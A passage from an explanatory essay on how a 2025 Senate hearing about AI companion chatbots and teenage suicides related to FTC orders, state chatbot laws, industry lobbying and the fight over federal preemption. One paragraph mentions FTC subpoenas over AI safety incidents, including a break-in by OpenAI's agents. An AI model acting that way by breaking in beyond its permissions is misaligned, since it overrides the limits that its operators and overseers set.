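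Even in this case, the hearing was one of several pressures on Character.AI. The FTC had issued it an order on 11 September. On the day of the hearing, families filed new lawsuits against the company, including one over the death of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado whose case Torney and Klobuchar both mentioned. The reason the company gave, questions from regulators and news reports, could cover all of these events.

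The GUARD Act may have mattered more than the testimony. Keesing and Sunderland describe a similar case, in which Meta announced changes to teenagers' Instagram accounts the day after a House committee scheduled a markup of the Kids Online Safety Act. In both cases a company acted within a day of a step towards legislation. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, and large companies announce safety features so often that some announcements will come within a day of congressional action by chance.

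Several things could explain Meta's changes to its chatbots. It had restricted what they could discuss with teenagers in late August. In October it promised to let parents switch off private chats with its AI characters, and in January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to those characters while it built a new version. Meta said parents had asked for more control. It was also about to go on trial in New Mexico over child safety.

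Five days before the hearing, Axios' *OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI face chatbot scrutiny from FTC* (2025) reported that OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI had announced teen-safety measures. Hawley could fairly have called these measures late or inadequate, but he told the hearing that the companies were doing "nothing" about suicides.

### The Federal Trade Commission got there first

On 11 September 2025, the FTC, which enforces consumer protection law, sent orders to Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It wanted to know how the companies made money from users' attention, approved characters, tested for harm before and after release, and enforced their age limits (FTC, 2025). It sent the orders under section 6(b), which lets it study an industry without a specific law enforcement purpose.

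The FTC had its own reasons to act. One commissioner, Melissa Holyoak, had already called for a study of companion chatbots, according to the law firm DLA Piper's client note *AI companion bots* (2025). Prinstein told the hearing that the American Psychological Association had complained to the FTC about chatbots that suggest they have medical qualifications. The FTC had also been investigating OpenAI since 2023 (Claims Journal, 2025). The vote to issue the orders was 3–0, but all three commissioners were Republicans, so it doesn't show agreement between the parties.

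If anything, Hawley followed the FTC. He demanded documents from five companies a week after the FTC had sent orders to all five or their parents. The FTC's demands also had more force. DLA Piper points out that the agency can go to federal court if a company fails to comply, whereas Hawley sent his letters without a subpoena. But FTC studies of this kind often take years, and the agency does not seem to have published its findings by early December 2026.

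The FTC's October 2026 subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic concerned safety incidents, such as the break-in by OpenAI's agents, rather than children's use of chatbots. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) first reported them. Each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of that article, *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026).

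News of the FTC's investigation into OpenAI and Anthropic broke on the day of Hawley's hearing on rogue AI (Walker, 2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*). But the hearing didn't start the investigation, which the FTC had begun in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The safety incidents probably prompted both.

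OpenAI said it would "engage constructively with the FTC" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). Later in October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Hawley had twice invited company heads to testify about AI, without success. An agency can compel executives to testify under oath, but it normally questions them in private.

### The states and Google

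California's SB 243 was nearly finished when Hawley's hearing began. The state Senate had passed it in June 2025, and the legislature gave it final approval on 11 September. *Conservative Opposition to AI Moratorium Emerges, CA Advances Chatbot Bill*, a newsletter from the campaign group Tech Oversight, gives the Senate vote as 28 to 4. The law requires companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Garcia's story influenced the law, but she had already told it while campaigning for the bill in California, months before she testified in Washington.

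On the day he signed SB 243, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that Common Sense Media had sponsored. It would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to minors unless they could show that the chatbots were not foreseeably capable of certain harms. Newsom feared it would amount to a total ban for minors. Four weeks earlier, Torney and Garcia had asked senators for such a ban. The hearing evidently hadn't won over even a governor who wanted to regulate.

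Most state activity came later. Legislators in 49 states and the District of Columbia have introduced 464 bills since 2025 on chatbot safeguards and on AI in areas such as healthcare, according to PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026). Lisa Callan, who sponsored Washington State's chatbot law, said that lives were being lost and that she would prefer a national rule, "but we can't wait." In Colorado, Sean Camacho said he proposed his bill because of complaints from constituents, and that only the state's tax-limitation law came up more often, according to KSJD's *AI chatbots operating in Colorado would have to take steps to protect* (2026). Neither legislator cited the Senate hearing in these explanations, and Callan's remarks suggest that Congress influenced her mainly by failing to act.

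The Colorado bill also shows how a family can lose control over how its story is used. State senator Kyle Mullica invoked Juliana Peralta's death while persuading colleagues to toughen the bill's rules on sexual content, and the Senate then passed it by 24 votes to 11. But Juliana's mother, Cynthia Montoya, fought the bill, according to the Miami Herald. Governor Jared Polis signed the bill on 29 May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Fox and Shah, 2026, *Colorado's New Chatbot Law May Be Defined By Its Carveouts*).

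Those exemptions were not unique to Colorado. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho in March 2026. All six resembled a recent Oregon bill but were easier on companies:

- Five of them exempted chatbots housed within another service, which could let out Meta and Google.
- They limited lawsuits, and the most restrictive left enforcement to the state attorney general alone.
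- They applied the rules for children only when a company had good reason to know that a user was a minor, or when a minor held the account.

Google publicly supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes to Hawaii's bill at a hearing. Transformer said the bills' similar wording pointed to coordination but did not establish who had written them. In September 2026, NPR reported on Google's part in drafting state chatbot bills.

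Companies often propose wording to legislators, and they may know which rules would work. The Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, objected even to the bills' wording of the rules on minors. It argued that Hawaii's version, which applies when a company has "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that a user is a minor, could force companies to check ages or collect too much data. Privacy groups make a similar argument against the GUARD Act. But exemptions for chatbots inside larger services are hard to justify on privacy grounds. Torney's worst test results came from Meta AI, which is built into Instagram and WhatsApp.

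Google has also published proposals for a federal law in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, which supports notices that chatbots are not sentient, a ban on "gamified rewards", and a procedure for directing users to help when they ask about self-harm. These proposals are closer to SB 243 than to the GUARD Act's ban. Public concern about chatbots made some regulation likely, so a company gains more by shaping the rules than by opposing all of them. The parents' testimony may have added to that concern without giving them much say in the text of the rules.

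### Child safety and the fight over preemption

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Cruz pushed for a version of this moratorium in the Senate. Blackburn negotiated a compromise with him that shortened it to five years and exempted some state laws, including those on children's online safety. She then abandoned the deal because the exemption would not have protected a state law that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. She said Congress shouldn't block the states until it had passed protections such as the Kids Online Safety Act.

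On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. Opposition was weaker than the margin suggests, since Cruz voted to remove it once he had lost. But the dispute over Blackburn's exemption shows that child safety was already central to the fight eleven weeks before the chatbot hearing.

At that hearing, Klobuchar warned that without state laws "we would basically have nothing", then asked whether anyone wanted to stop states from regulating AI. After Garcia and Raine answered, she added that state action sometimes gets the federal government to act. That gives companies a reason to want preemption and parents a reason to oppose it, because a company facing many different state laws may accept a federal one it would otherwise resist.

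In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It set up a group in the Justice Department to sue states and called for a federal law that would override state AI rules, except child-safety protections. The exception looks like a concession to the argument Blackburn had won in July. Senators from both parties repeated that argument at the September hearing, but nothing shows that the hearing itself persuaded the White House.

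Six months after Trump warned states against legislating on AI, they were "increasingly doing just that", according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

By June 2026, child safety had also become something to bargain with. Stan reported that the White House offered to support children's online safety laws if Congress blocked state AI laws, and that free-speech groups objected to the trade. In the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan proposed a narrower deal in a draft that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) specified that the draft covered laws on AI development. A law about what chatbots may say to children might therefore survive, though companies could argue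 that it regulates development if complying requires them to retrain a model.

The Senate's September 2026 draft on catastrophic risks would also have overridden state laws. None of these proposals has passed. The parents' cause gives opponents of preemption their most popular example, but it also gives supporters a valuable concession to offer in exchange for preemption.

### What research on hearings can add

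Political scientists have long debated whether committees mainly gather information or serve their parties. *C-QUERI* (Rudra, Magleby and Sikdar, 2025) presents a dataset for studying this through the questions senators and representatives ask. It covers 16,130 hearings from 2003 to early 2022, with 1,774 committee members and 69,149 witnesses. Software split the transcripts into about 3.3 million utterances, each an unbroken stretch of speech by one person, and labelled the questions and answers.

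The researchers then tested whether other software could tell a questioner's party from the text. The software was right 59% of the time, about eight percentage points better than always guessing the larger group. Party clearly affects questioning, but much less in some settings than in others. Accuracy ranged from little better than chance in some committees to over 70% in others, and also varied with the type of hearing and with whether one party controlled the government.

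The labels are imperfect. In a check of 5,000 utterances, the software split about 94% correctly. It was less reliable at recognising questions, finding 291 of 379 in a hand-labelled sample. *C-QUERI* reports 87% accuracy for questions and answers together, but the totals in its text (671 correct out of 800) give 84%. The collection also ends before ChatGPT appeared, and it records only what people said, so it can't show what happened afterwards.

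The most useful idea for understanding the AI hearings is that senators can use questions to accuse or perform. Most of the leading questions at the chatbot hearing came from Hawley, a Republican, and Klobuchar, a Democrat. They were performing against the companies rather than each other, so a measure of party differences could easily rate a hearing like this as nonpartisan and miss how one-sided it was.

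In *When Do Politicians Grandstand?* (2021), Ju Yeon Park scored members' statements in 12,820 House hearings from 1997 to 2016 by how far they sent a political message instead of seeking information. People judged a sample, and software trained on their judgments scored the rest. Park argued that members grandstand when they have little power to legislate, and found more grandstanding among the minority party when the other party controlled the government.

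That finding seems to fit the chatbot hearing poorly. Republicans controlled the government, yet two Republicans, Hawley with his posters and Blackburn with her telephone number, did most of the performing. Park's broader argument fits better, because neither senator could move a bill alone as a subcommittee chair, and both wanted more regulation than their party's leaders did. The Senate may also work differently from the House.

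In a later study, Park found that House members who grandstanded more gained votes at the next election, but donors did not reward them for it. Senators can therefore benefit from a hearing even if no law follows. Blackburn was running for governor of Tennessee when she read out her number. She had also worked on children's online safety for years, so ambition and conviction could both explain why she read it out.

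*How Are Politicians Informed?* (2023), by Pamela Ban, Ju Yeon Park and Hye Young You, covers 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 hearings from 1960 to 2018. They found that some kinds of witness provide more analysis than others, and that partisan considerations affect whom committees invite. Hawley's panel of three parents and two critics of the industry is consistent with a chair choosing witnesses for a purpose. But the study can't show whether a different panel would have led to a different bill, because committees don't choose witnesses at random.

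### Four possible effects

**Putting chatbots on the agenda.** Chatbots were already on the agenda outside Congress before the hearing. On 25 August, 44 attorneys general had warned 13 technology companies about chatbots and children, and the FTC and California had acted by 11 September. Husted had also introduced his chatbot bill in the Senate earlier that month.

The hearing may have helped produce a bill specifically about chatbots. Blumenthal told the parents that senators could add chatbots to the Kids Online Safety Act or do "something separately", and he and Hawley chose a separate bill. The hearing also gave families a continuing role. Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots* (2026) reported that parents wrote to the leaders of the Judiciary and Commerce committees just before the GUARD Act markup in April 2026.

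The hearings supplied few new facts, because the lawsuits, the leaked Meta guidelines and Common Sense Media's research had already made most of the main ones public. Doe's account of arbitration was new to the public, and the AI LEAD Act bars contract terms like those she described. But Durbin announced that bill by name before she spoke, so her testimony may have supported a clause that his staff had already written.

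The strongest case that the hearing changed something is that it helped build agreement between the parties. In his opening statement, Durbin described the AI LEAD Act as legislation he wanted "to talk to Senator Hawley about". Thirteen days later, Hawley was his co-sponsor. Durbin also said that testimony from families had helped unite the committee behind its earlier bills on child exploitation.

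Much of the agreement predated the hearing. The Senate had passed the Kids Online Safety Act overwhelmingly in 2024, and Hawley had wanted to let people sue AI companies since 2023. Only seven of the 22 senators who approved the GUARD Act had attended the hearing. The other 15 may have watched it or read the testimony, but they could also have voted for the bill because protecting children is popular and voting against the bill is risky. The hearing probably helped extend an existing alliance to chatbots more quickly.

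**Pressure on companies.** The hearing probably influenced when OpenAI published Altman's post, and it may have contributed, through the GUARD Act, to Character.AI's ban. Lawsuits were at least as important, since they threatened companies with damages and the disclosure of internal documents. Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026) argued that the growing number of cases could also push Congress to set national standards before judges set them in practice.

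Character.AI's internal messages from September and October 2025 would show how much its managers talked about the hearing, the bill, the FTC and the lawsuits. A trial might have made those messages public, but the company settled with Garcia and several other families in January 2026.
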